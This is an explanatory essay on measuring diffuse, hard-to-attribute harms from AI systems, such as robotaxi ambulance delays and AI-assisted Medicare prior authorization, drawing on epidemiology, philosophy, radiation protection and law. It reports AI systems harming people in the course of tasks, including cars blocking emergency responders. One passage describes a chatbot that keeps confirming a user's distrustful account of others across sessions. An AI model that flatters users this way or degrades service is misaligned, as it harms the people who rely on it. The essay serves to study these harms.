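# Measuring AI harms when no single outcome depends on the system's behavior

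## The problem and the basic quantities

An AI system can do harm without causing a recognisable accident. It may slow a service down a little, add a step to getting what people need, or give slightly worse answers than it should. Diffuse degradation is a small worsening of this kind that is spread over many people and rarely decides what happens to any one of them. Most methods for measuring it come from epidemiology, the study of how illness and death vary across populations. Much of the direct evidence concerns ambulances and hospitals, where staff routinely record times and deaths.

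Suppose that driverless cars in a large city add a minute to many ambulance responses. For nearly every patient, the delay changes nothing. Someone with a broken wrist waits slightly longer and heals as before, and someone whose heart stopped long before the call dies either way. In a summary of *Using Red Lights and Sirens for Emergency Ambulance Response* (2020), Smith reports that crews performed a potentially life-saving intervention in 6.9% of calls, based on a generous list of 42 interventions that included medications and advance alerts to the hospital. A reviewer who examined the city's deaths one at a time might find none that the delay clearly caused. Yet if the delay is fatal for even a few patients in every ten thousand, more people die over the year than would have without the cars.

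### Delay, friction and minor error

The simplest form of diffuse degradation is delay, where the same service arrives later. NHTSA (2026), the US regulator of vehicle safety, wrote to developers of driverless cars in July that it had identified "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and argued that a car in an ambulance's way is no longer a minor software fault. Its letter is good evidence that these delays happen, but it does not show how much harm they do, because it does not report the number of incidents, the minutes lost or patient outcomes.

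Friction is an added step that people may complete late or give up on. A current example is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Since January 1, 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private companies review the requests using tools that may include AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies can earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim. However, a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Within about three months of the launch, the federal agency in charge had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials.

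In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients describe the trial as full of red tape, while federal officials argue that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs. Cohen (2026) goes further in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, finding widespread delays, denials and reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages of government records. Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which sued for the records and so has a side in the dispute. Still, the regulator's own letters make it hard to doubt that the administrative problems are real. But complaints can't show whether patients in the six states ended up in worse health than similar patients elsewhere.

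A minor error is an output slightly worse than it should have been, but not bad enough for anyone to report. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible and contains nothing prohibited, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same account, and the user may find alternatives harder to consider. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system. They are mainly concerned with harm that builds up as one person keeps using a system. The same slight tendency to agree could also cause diffuse harm across a large population, where each person encounters it only once or twice.

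A crash has a time, a place and an injured person, so an investigator can ask about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to that person had the system behaved differently. For example, the pedestrian would have been unhurt if the car had braked. When the harm is a lost minute, the counterfactual usually can't be determined, even for a known patient. San Francisco's fire department said in 2023 that stalled Cruise robotaxis had delayed an ambulance whose patient died, and the company disputed this.

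### An invented example

In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, 100,000 patients each have a 5.0% risk of dying, and a small delay raises that risk to 5.1%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the delay | 100,000 × 5.0% | 5,000 |
| Deaths with the delay | 100,000 × 5.1% | 5,100 |
| Risk difference | 5.1% − 5.0% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Relative risk | 5.1% ÷ 5.0% | 1.02 |
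| Excess deaths | 5,100 − 5,000 | 100 |
| Number exposed per extra death | 1 ÷ 0.001 | 1,000 |

The risk difference is the risk with the degradation minus the risk without it, and the relative risk is the first risk divided by the second. Excess deaths are the deaths beyond the number expected without the degradation. The last row gives the average number of patients who have to go through the delay for one more of them to die.

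These quantities all describe the same change, but a relative risk of 1.02 looks negligible and a hundred deaths does not. Relative risk also leaves out how common the outcome was to begin with. If the patients had started from a 0.5% risk, the same relative risk would mean 10 excess deaths, or one extra death per 10,000 patients. In medicine, the equivalent figure for benefits is the number needed to treat, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one to benefit. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* (2025) notes that this number falls as the outcome becomes more frequent.

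Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome times its severity, summed over everyone exposed. If death is the only outcome and each death counts as one, the expected harm of the delay is 100,000 × 0.001, or 100 again. Outcomes other than death need different units. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* (2026) cites an estimate that each minute sooner that a patient gets a thrombectomy, the physical removal of a clot from an artery in the brain, adds a week of functional independence. If 1,000 such patients each lost one minute, the expected loss would be 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, of functional independence. The week is an average, and it may be that none of the 1,000 patients loses exactly that much.

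A fair total also counts the harm that the delay prevents. According to the same stroke paper, ambulances that use lights and sirens crash more than twice as often as those that don't, so saving a minute this way adds risk. WISeR's reviews may likewise spare some patients a procedure that would not have helped them.

The stroke estimate is one point on a dose-response curve, which describes how risk changes as the delay grows. If we treat the curve as a straight line, one minute lost by each of 1,000 patients does as much total harm as ten minutes lost by each of 100. If the true curve is flat for the first few minutes and steep afterwards, the thousand single minutes do almost no harm. If it is steepest at the start, they do more harm than the straight line suggests. The harm also depends on which delay the curve measures. The stroke study found that lights and sirens were associated with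 a faster scan on arrival at the hospital but not with faster treatment, so a minute saved in traffic may not lead to earlier treatment. Presumably, a minute lost in traffic sometimes doesn't delay treatment either.

Ordinary records can give a misleading curve because of confounding, in which a third factor affects both the delay and the outcome and distorts the apparent link between them. This probably happened in the ambulance study that Smith summarises, where potentially life-saving interventions became somewhat rarer as response times grew. The study's interpretation was that the time saved by lights and sirens had not reduced the need for such interventions. But dispatchers and crews may hurry most to the callers who sound sickest, so that slow responses go mainly to people who were never in much danger. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. When it is strong, simply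 comparing fast and slow ambulances can make delay look harmless, or even good for patients.

### Rose's prevention paradox

The standard argument for taking a change of 0.1 points seriously comes from epidemiology. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) distinguished why a particular person fell ill from why one population has more illness than another, two questions that medicine tends to treat as one. The causes of individual cases may differ from the causes of the overall rate, and Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk.

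One of Rose's illustrations was Down's syndrome, whose risk rises steeply with the mother's age. Mothers aged 40 and over faced by far the highest individual risk, but they had only 1% of births and accounted for 13% of cases. About half the cases were born to mothers under 30, who faced a risk of less than one in a thousand but had 78% of the births.

Suppose that, in the example of the invented patients, a second system fails badly for only 500 people and raises their risk of death from 5% to 15%. Deaths among them would rise from 25 to 75. Those 50 extra deaths are half the number caused by the delay, which raised everyone's risk by 0.1 percentage points. Yet a hospital would probably notice and switch off the second system rather than the first.

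Rose concluded that a measure that brings much benefit to a population offers little to each person in it, which is now known as the prevention paradox. Removing the delay would save 100 lives, but each patient would gain only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them, so few patients have much reason to press for it. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) describes the result as an "individualising pull", in which resources and evaluation shift towards identifiable people at high risk.

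The pattern holds for some conditions and not for others. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, followed a population sample for 29 years and concluded that most future cases of dementia will arise among people at normal risk. Most people at high risk did not develop it during the study. But *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that where many cases do arise in a high-risk group, concentrating on that group can be more efficient. The distribution of risk also matters for delay. A rise of 0.1 points is an average over 100,000 patients, and it could come from a tiny increase for all of them or from an increase of 10 points for 1,000 of them and none for the rest. The total is 100 deaths in both cases. In the second, a city could prevent nearly all the harm by clearing the road for ambulances to those 1,000 patients,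 if dispatchers could identify them.

Rose also warns that if everyone in a population has the same exposure, studies that compare people within it will fail to detect the exposure's effect. If everyone in a country smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he observed, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease, because only inherited susceptibility would separate the sick from the healthy. Similarly, if every ambulance in a city meets the same robotaxis, comparing patients within that city can show which patients were frail but not how the cars affected them. Detecting that effect requires a comparison with another city, or with the same city at another time.

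Even when exposure varies, it may explain little about individuals. Marmot notes in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose, that most smokers do not die of lung cancer, yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths in one study of British civil servants occurred in smokers. The effect of smoking is easy to see in those deaths because smoking multiplies the risk many times over. An exposure with a relative risk of 1.02 would not produce such a lopsided pattern.

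### Why ordinary tests miss a shift this small

Developers usually test an AI system by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a fall in accuracy from 95.0% to 94.9% is one question, while chance in the choice of questions moves the score by about 0.7 points. A larger benchmark would measure accuracy more precisely, but it would still score answers, and the harm lies in what happens to people afterwards. Li and colleagues warn that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a system's outputs does not show that the system is safe for sustained use. Output tests have a clear target and a repeatable score, whereas researchers studying changes in people's lives must first choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline.

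Incident counts depend on someone noticing an incident. In the invented example, 5,100 people die, and nothing distinguishes the 100 extra deaths from the 5,000 that would have occurred anyway. Someone may record a backlog or a blocked ambulance, but usually as a nuisance, without noting what happened to the patient.

Crash rates don't count delays that a vehicle causes without crashing. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and it defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for three minutes without touching anything falls outside that definition. NHTSA can still look into non-crash incidents by other means, but the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) described the order in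 a 2026 comment as the agency's primary structured source of timely, mandatory incident data. A company can therefore have an excellent crash record even if its cars often delay ambulances. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, describes roughly this combination. The robotaxi operator Waymo has data showing far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, while a CNN investigation found that its cars disrupt emergency responses. The avoided crashes may well outweigh the delays, but nobody can work that out from crash data alone.

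The death total would not reveal the delay either, because a year with 5,100 deaths would not look unusual. With 100,000 patients at a 5.0% risk, chance alone typically moves the number of deaths by about 70 in either direction from one year to the next, and a bad flu season or a hot summer can move it further.

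## How a delay that rarely decides an outcome can still raise the death rate

In the invented example, a small delay raises the risk of death from 5.0% to 5.1% but leaves the outcome the same for almost every patient. A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose each patient has a time limit, counted from the emergency call, after which help comes too late. Someone who is bleeding heavily might have a limit of nine minutes. A patient nobody could have saved has a limit of zero, and a patient with a broken wrist has no limit.

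Suppose ambulances usually arrive t minutes after the call, and a delay of d minutes makes them arrive at t + d. The delay decides the outcome only for patients whose limit falls between those two times.

| When the patient's limit falls | Patients | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before t | 5,000 | Die | Die |
| Between t and t + d | 100 | Survive | Die |
| After t + d, or never | 94,900 | Survive | Survive |

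Let F(t) be the share of patients whose limit has passed by time t, which is also the share who die when help takes t minutes. Among N patients:

Extra deaths = N × [F(t + d) − F(t)] ≈ N × f(t) × d

Here f(t) is the density of limits, meaning the share of all patients who reach their limit per minute around time t. If the delay in the example lasts one minute, f(t) is 0.001 per minute, and the number of extra deaths is 100,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 100.

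F is the dose-response curve for delay, and f is its slope. If risk rises by 0.1 percentage points per minute, one patient in a thousand reaches the limit during the next minute. A company whose cars delayed 100,000 patients by a minute each could therefore truthfully report that the delay made no difference to 99.9% of them, even though 100 people died because of it.

Ambulance response times vary, but the formula needs only a small change to account for this. A patient's margin is the time between the ambulance's arrival and the patient's limit. A delay kills the patients whose margin is shorter than the delay, and f becomes the density of margins just above zero. A patient with a severe bleed may have less margin after a four-minute response than someone with a mild infection has after a twenty-minute one. If robotaxis mostly delayed crews heading to patients with little margin, a city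 that multiplied the average delay by the average slope would underestimate the deaths.

A fixed limit is also a simplification, because whether a particular patient survives a nine-minute wait may depend on luck. In that case the delay raises each patient's chance of dying, and adding up those increases gives the same expected number of extra deaths. Both versions assume that waiting never helps anyone.

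The multiplication is accurate only while the slope stays roughly constant over the length of the delay. Suppose the slope starts at 0.1 points per minute and grows by 0.02 points with each further minute. Five minutes of delay would then cause 750 deaths among the 100,000 patients, while the simple formula predicts 500. This error is negligible for very short delays. If sixty causes each add one second to every response, each accounts for fewer than two expected deaths, and together they account for about 100.

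### Slack, batches and delays that overlap

A minute lost on the road often delays treatment by less than a minute, but the formula counts it in full. Suppose an ambulance reaches the hospital and the patient then waits five minutes for a bed. Had the ambulance come a minute later, the patient would have waited four minutes and started treatment at the same time. If the patient would have waited s minutes without the delay, a delay of d minutes on the road postpones treatment by only d − s minutes, or not at all when s is larger than d.

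This kind of slack can greatly reduce the total. Suppose 80% of the patients in the example would have waited at least a minute for a bed, the rest would have gone straight in, and the two groups are otherwise alike. If only hospital treatment matters, the delay now causes about 20 deaths instead of 100. But a patient whose heart has stopped needs a defibrillator from the ambulance crew, so the lost minute matters even if there is a queue at the hospital. A patient who arrives late may also lose a place in the queue and wait longer, while another patient waits less.

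Batching looks similar to slack but behaves quite differently. Suppose a hospital laboratory runs a blood test every 30 minutes. A sample delayed by a minute will usually make the same run, but one time in thirty it will miss the run and lose half an hour. The average loss is still one minute, but it all falls on a few patients. This result depends on samples arriving evenly throughout the half hour. If couriers reliably deliver them ten minutes before each run, a one-minute delay has no effect. If couriers reliably deliver them only seconds before, the same delay makes almost every sample miss its run.

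Delays can also interact. Suppose a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for three minutes while the surgeon is stuck in a lift for the same three minutes, and the operation starts three minutes late. Removing either delay alone would not have made it start sooner, so an investigator who assessed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a similar case in which two people shoot a third and either shot alone would have killed. Neither person made a difference given what the other did, but Parfit argues that both acted wrongly because they killed the victim together. Investigators therefore need to ask what would have happened without the whole set of delays, as well as without each one.

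Other interactions make the total larger than the formula's estimate. If another patient is already waiting, a crew that finishes one call a minute late also reaches the next a minute late, so both patients are delayed by a minute. Where the curve steepens, two delays in a row do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

### The dispute over harms that nobody notices

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to add up effects this small, and much of the debate starts from another of Parfit's cases. In the "Bad Old Days", a thousand torturers each turn a switch a thousand times on their own victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but each victim ends up in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly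 worse.

Parfit thinks these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as they did before, and that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Otherwise no single turn makes the pain worse, and if pain that is no worse at each step is no worse at the end, then a thousand turns do not make it worse either, which is absurd. Still, many people doubt that an unnoticeable change in pain can matter, so Parfit prefers to base the argument on what the torturers do together. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, finds this incomplete because Parfit still has to explain why a torturer whose turn made no difference cannot deny being part of the group that caused the pain.

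When the outcome is death, most of this puzzle goes away. Parfit points out that a dose of radiation may cause a fatal cancer many years later without anyone discovering the cause. The harm is still perceptible, as it is when a lost minute leads to a death. The puzzle is harder to dismiss for friction. If a chatbot wastes four seconds for each of a million people, the total is about 46 days, but it is fair to ask whether any of those people is worse off in a way that matters.

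Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to remove the puzzle by arguing that every such case has a threshold. If we asked the victim "Are you in pain?" at each setting of the machine, the answer would be no at the start and yes at the end. It must therefore change at some step, and at that step one more turn makes a difference to how the victim feels. The change may be slight, and Kagan suggests that a victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

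If there is always a threshold, an act that will probably change nothing can still have an expected harm. Kagan's main example is a shop that orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever it has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. Strictly, whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If the shop sells 67 chickens, no customer made a difference, because it would also have ordered two crates after 66 sales. If it sells exactly 75, every customer made a difference, because any one of them could have prevented the third crate by not buying. A customer who cannot predict the total should still expect an effect of one chicken on average, just as a sample that arrives a minute late loses a minute on average.

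Nefsky replied in the same year that in some cases a person's act has no chance at all of making a difference, according to the summary in Nefsky (2016), *Featured Philosop-her*. Part of the difficulty is that boundaries can be vague, since there may be no exact point at which discomfort becomes pain. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that the reply exposes serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but does not show that the conclusion is false. This vagueness matters little for deaths, because even if patients' chances of survival may decline gradually, a hospital can say by the end of the month who is alive.

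*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) raises an objection that bears directly on delay and applies even if every case has a threshold. In Budolfson's example, Richard makes paper T-shirts. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but a customer who knows the sales history should expect a purchase to have almost no effect on production, because there is almost no chance that it will be sale number 18,001. The unsold shirts are a buffer. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have buffers at every stage, and that their reliability matters more than their size. For instance, meat that passes its date on the shelf may absorb the effect of one shopper's choice before it reaches a farm.

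Budolfson concludes that the expected effect of one more act can be far below the average effect of all such acts. Norcross, whose argument about eating meat was one of the targets, replied in 2020 that the critics had not undermined the original calculations, and that even significantly different calculations could still support the same advice.

Budolfson is almost certainly right about the T-shirts. Kagan allows for such cases, since a customer who somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day would also know that one more purchase changed nothing. How much people know about their distance from a threshold is still in dispute, and it varies from one supply chain to another. There is also a limit to what buffers can do. In a passage Budolfson quotes, the philosopher Allan Gibbard observes that the effect of many acts is the sum of the effects of adding them one at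 a time. At least one step must therefore have an effect as large as the average, even if the next one does not.

To estimate the harm of a small delay from a dose-response curve, an analyst needs the slope at the time when ambulances actually arrive. Suppose the risk of death is 5% when help takes ten minutes and 25% when it takes thirty. The average slope between those points is one percentage point per minute, which would mean 1,000 extra deaths from delaying 100,000 patients by one minute each. But if the curve is nearly flat at first and climbs steeply after twenty minutes, the slope at ten minutes might be only 0.1 points per minute, and the same delay at that point would cause 100 deaths.

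Even so, a buffer that makes one purchase harmless won't necessarily make a delay harmless. Richard's customers all face one threshold, well away from his usual sales, while each patient has their own limit, which varies with age, illness and luck. For a one-minute delay to kill nobody, every one of the 100,000 patients would have to be someone who would have died anyway or who could have waited more than a minute longer. Slack at the hospital could make the delay harmless for some patients, but without something like that, it would be a strange coincidence if the delay killed nobody.

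### Adding up small doses of radiation

Radiation protection has faced the same problem for decades. Its experts measure dose in sieverts, a unit that adjusts for how harmful different kinds of radiation are to different organs. Most people receive a few thousandths of a sievert (millisieverts) a year from natural sources. *Publication 103*, the 2007 recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), sets out the standard approach. It assumes that below about 100 millisieverts, each increase in dose raises the probability of cancer or heritable disease proportionately, and that no dose is completely safe. Specialists call this the linear no-threshold model. For fatal risk, the ICRP retains an estimate of about 5% per sievert.

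If risk rises in a straight line with dose, the expected deaths are easy to calculate. Suppose a factory exposes ten million people to a hundredth of a millisievert each. Multiplying the number of people by the average dose gives a collective dose of 100 person-sieverts. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that means five expected deaths, though each person's risk has risen by only one in two million. The calculation has the same form as N × f × d, with radiation in place of minutes.

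Yet ICRP advises against calculating cancer deaths in this way from trivial doses to large populations, mainly because the effects of very low doses are uncertain. The five deaths are an estimate from a line that scientists fitted to data on people with much larger exposures, such as atomic bomb survivors, and then extended to low doses. ICRP calls the linear model a "prudent basis" for managing risk, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is correct. It recommends collective dose mainly for comparing ways to protect people, such as two designs for the same plant, and warns that totals over vast areas and long periods can mislead decision-makers. Before 2007, some members of a Nuclear Energy Agency committee had called such sums "somewhat problematic", although the committee regarded collective dose as an important tool.

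Some other effects of radiation seem to have thresholds, and others may. From animal data, ICRP judges that malformations in the womb have a threshold at around 100 milligrays (the gray is a unit of absorbed dose related to the sievert). For heart disease, stroke and several other illnesses, the data from atomic bomb survivors fit both a curve with no threshold and one with a threshold of about half a sievert. If the second curve is right, the factory causes no heart disease, and multiplying a slope from high doses by ten million people would predict deaths that never happen.

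The advice appears inconsistent. A regulator that uses the linear model to set limits for individuals, but refuses to multiply the risk across a large population, accepts a risk of one in two million for each person while rejecting its consequence for ten million people. The small size of the individual risk can't be the reason for this refusal. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If each of many components in many reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe would come fairly soon.

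Uncertainty is a better reason for the advice, but it doesn't make the expected number of deaths zero. An analyst who thinks the straight line and complete harmlessness are equally likely should expect 2.5 deaths from the factory. That figure can help a regulator decide how much to spend on a filter, but readers of a newspaper headline would mistake it for a count. The advice is more convincing as a rule against presenting such totals as findings than as a reason to leave small doses out of a decision. ICRP (2021) still describes collective effective dose as a valuable tool.

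ICRP also points out that people can avoid the need for protective action by artificially dividing one source into many small ones, or exaggerate it by lumping unrelated sources together. A robotaxi company could avoid action by assessing each car separately, since no single car delays many ambulances. A critic could exaggerate the need for action by adding delays from roadworks and double-parked vans to the company's own. The sensible unit to assess is whatever a single decision could change, which for a software fault is usually the whole fleet.

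### When adding up is justified

Ambulance delays are in one respect easier to study than low doses of radiation. If the factory's five deaths did occur, researchers could not distinguish them from the roughly two million cancer deaths expected anyway among those ten million people, and they have few ways to observe the curve at such small doses. But every day many ambulances arrive a minute earlier or later than usual, so researchers can in principle measure the slope at the point where a new delay would act, without extrapolating from much longer waits. Studies of response times try to do this, although confounding by indication can distort their results.

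To justify adding up the expected harm from many short delays, a study would need to cover delays about as long as those being assessed, on top of the waits patients already have. Comparing eight-minute and twenty-minute responses gives the average effect of each extra minute, which may be very different from the effect of one more minute at eight. The differences in delay should not depend on how ill the patients were. Researchers should also check whether patients who arrive a minute later start treatment a minute later. If slack absorbs the delay and treatment starts at the same time either way, the expected harm from delayed hospital care is close to zero, however many patients the cars held up.

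There can be biological reasons to expect a slope even when the data cannot measure it precisely. When the brain loses oxygen, damage accumulates by the minute, so the risk of death is unlikely to stay level for exactly the length of a typical traffic delay. There is no comparable reason to expect a slope for a sprained ankle. Analysts should therefore estimate the harm separately for each condition where possible, because applying the slope for cardiac arrests to every call would greatly exaggerate the number of deaths.

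Even good data may leave a wide range of possible effects. Suppose a study estimates that each minute of delay raises the death rate by 0.1 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from zero to 0.2. For 100,000 patients who each lose a minute, the estimate is 100 additional deaths, with a range from none to 200. A city can reasonably use the estimate of 100 when it decides whether to restrict the cars, but it can't yet say that the cars have caused any deaths.

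## Why the people harmed usually cannot be identified or counted

Even if a perfect experiment on an enormous number of patients confirmed that the delay in the invented example adds 100 deaths, the city still couldn't name the patients the delay killed or say how many there were.

The difficulty is that 100 is a net figure. Each patient would have one outcome with the delay and one without it, but experiences only one of them. The experiment therefore shows how many people die in each condition, but not how many would die only with the delay, only without it, or either way. Both right-hand columns below fit its results.

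| Without the delay | With the delay | If the delay kills as few as possible | If it kills as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Dies | 100 | 5,100 |
| Dies | Survives | 0 | 5,000 |
| Dies | Dies | 5,000 | 0 |
| Survives | Survives | 94,900 | 89,900 |

In each column, 5,000 people die without the delay and 5,100 die with it, so the delay must kill 100 more people than it saves. The number killed could be anywhere from 100, if the delay saves no one, to 5,100, if everyone who dies with the delay would have lived without it.

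Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share of people who fare worse under a change than they would have without it the fraction negatively affected. When the outcome is death and the change raises the risk, the bounds are:

Risk with − risk without ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ the smaller of (share surviving without, share dying with)

For the delay, that gives a range from 0.1% to 5.1%. Kallus proves that these bounds are the tightest the data allow, so enrolling more patients would not narrow them. The data determine the fraction exactly only in special cases, such as when nobody dies in one of the two conditions.

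The same ambiguity affects A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a product. If half of users renew their subscriptions under each version, the new one may have changed nobody's decision. It may also have won over half of the users and driven away the other half.

### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm using this comparison within a person. An action's harm is how much better off the person would have been under some default action, or zero if they would have been no better off. Benefit is the reverse. The expected counterfactual harm, calculated before anyone acts, is the average harm over everything that might happen. If death is the only outcome that counts, this average equals the fraction negatively affected.

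Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition of harm with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but half of those killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 10%, compared with zero for the first. They think doctors would rightly prefer the first.

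They also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the net effect. Both treatments have a net effect of 30 percentage points, which is 30 minus 0 for the safer treatment and 40 minus 10 for the other. An experiment can measure this net effect, but separating it into benefit and harm requires a causal model of how each patient would respond.

The definition also needs a default to compare against, and the choice of default can determine whether the system counts as having done harm. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for a drug and a standard clinical policy for medical negligence. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, it caused the whole delay compared with an empty road, but did no harm compared with a human-driven car that would have blocked the ambulance for just as long.

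### What narrows the range

The easiest way to get a single number is to assume that the delay never helps anyone, so it saves no one and kills exactly 100 people. The time-limit model of delay used this assumption, which is close to the truth for most emergencies. Nobody seriously believes the other extreme, that a minute's delay saves all 5,000 patients who would otherwise have died.

Still, there are small exceptions, such as a patient who reaches hospital a minute later and might happen to meet a better surgeon. Queues are a more important exception, because when a patient loses a place, someone else is treated sooner. If the delay caused a net 100 deaths but 20 people lived because they were treated sooner, it killed 120 people. Kallus's bounds do not cover these queue effects, because they assume that what happens to one person does not change the outcome for another.

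Information about patients can narrow the range without assuming anything about whether delay helps. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 patients are in cardiac arrest, of whom 4,500 die without the delay and 4,600 die with it. The other 95,000 patients have 500 deaths with or without the delay, though not necessarily the same 500 people. The delay can't have killed more than 500 of the patients in cardiac arrest, because only 500 of them would have survived without it. It also can't have killed more than 500 of the others, because only 500 of them die with it. The maximum number of patients the delay could have killed therefore falls from 5,100 to 1,000.

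This works because the diagnosis predicts the outcome well. Splitting patients by the day of the week would hardly change the range. In a simulation by Kallus, the bounds ran from 0% to 50% when the patients' recorded characteristics predicted nothing, and narrowed toward 25% as those characteristics became more predictive.

Covariates can also raise the minimum. If the delay added 150 deaths in one part of the city and reduced deaths by 50 elsewhere, at least 150 people died because of it, even though the net figure is 100. Kallus found a similar pattern in data from an experiment with unemployed people in France. Moving them from privately run to publicly run job counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. The averages alone were consistent with the change hurting nobody. With covariates included, the minimum rose above zero, so some people who would have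 found work under the private scheme must have stayed unemployed under the public one.

Even then, the analysis doesn't show which people were harmed. Kallus suggests looking at groups with a negative average effect. That is a sensible place to start, but not everyone in such a group was necessarily harmed.

### Whether the delay caused one particular death

The same limits apply when a family asks whether a delay killed their relative. The probability of necessity is the chance that a person who was exposed and had the bad outcome would have escaped it without the exposure. If the delay never helps anyone, 100 of the 5,100 people who die after it would otherwise have lived, so for one of them chosen at random:

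Probability of necessity = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = 100 ÷ 5,100 ≈ 2%

Without that assumption, the number killed could be as high as 5,100, and the probability could be anything from 2% to 100%.

In most civil cases in the United States, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If the only evidence is statistical, many courts and experts translate this into a relative risk above 2. For example, if a delay doubled the risk of death among 100,000 people from 5% to 10%, it would cause 5,000 of the 10,000 deaths, which is exactly half and so just short of "more likely than not". With a relative risk of 1.02, the delay would cause 100 of 5,100 deaths. Under this standard, all 5,100 families would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 100 deaths it caused.

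Evidence about the individual can change this. If a heart monitor showed that a patient's heart stopped while the ambulance was stuck behind a car, the 2% figure would no longer apply. Such evidence is often missing or disputed, as when Cruise and San Francisco's fire department disagreed about a patient's death. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) describes an even stricter reading of US malpractice law, under which the harm must have been certain rather than highly probable.

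Some courts have responded with the doctrine of loss of chance, which treats the lost chance of survival as an injury in itself. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington State's Supreme Court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The claim would have failed the ordinary test because the patient would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis. England's highest court refused to extend the doctrine to a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

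Loss of chance only partly solves the problem for harms as small as the delay. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts multiplied the full damages for a death by the percentage points of survival lost. Under that formula, each of the 5,100 families would receive 0.1% of a full award, and the company would pay for about five deaths. This total is too small because it leaves out the 94,900 survivors, who ran the same extra risk. Courts have generally applied the doctrine only to patients who suffered the injury. A court could instead award each family 2% of full damages, to cover all 100 deaths. But few families would sue for that amount, and courts have mostly confined the doctrine to medical malpractice, where patients typically lose a much larger chance.

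### Deaths that come sooner

The 2% figure has another weakness, even if the delay never helps anyone. Epidemiologists call the share of deaths beyond the expected number the excess fraction, one of several quantities called the "attributable fraction". Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, noted that this fraction had been interpreted as the likelihood that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. They argued that it can differ from the etiologic fraction, the share of cases in which the exposure played a causal role.

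The excess fraction and the etiologic fraction can differ because a delay can hasten a death without changing the number of deaths in the period studied. Suppose the 5,100 are the people who die within 30 days of calling an ambulance. One of them dies on day 2 because of the delay, but would otherwise have died on day 20. This death is not an excess death, since it falls within the 30 days either way, but the delay shortened the patient's life by 18 days. In the extreme case, the delay could have hastened all 5,100 deaths. The etiologic fraction would then be 100%, while the excess fraction would still be 2%.

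A relative risk below 2 doesn't show that an exposure probably played no part in a death. If the exposure never helps, the excess fraction is only the minimum probability that it played a part, and courts that treat it as the actual probability may reject valid claims. How much this matters for a delayed ambulance depends on the patient's condition. A patient with a severe brain injury may die days earlier because of a delay, while someone who is choking will usually either die at once or recover.

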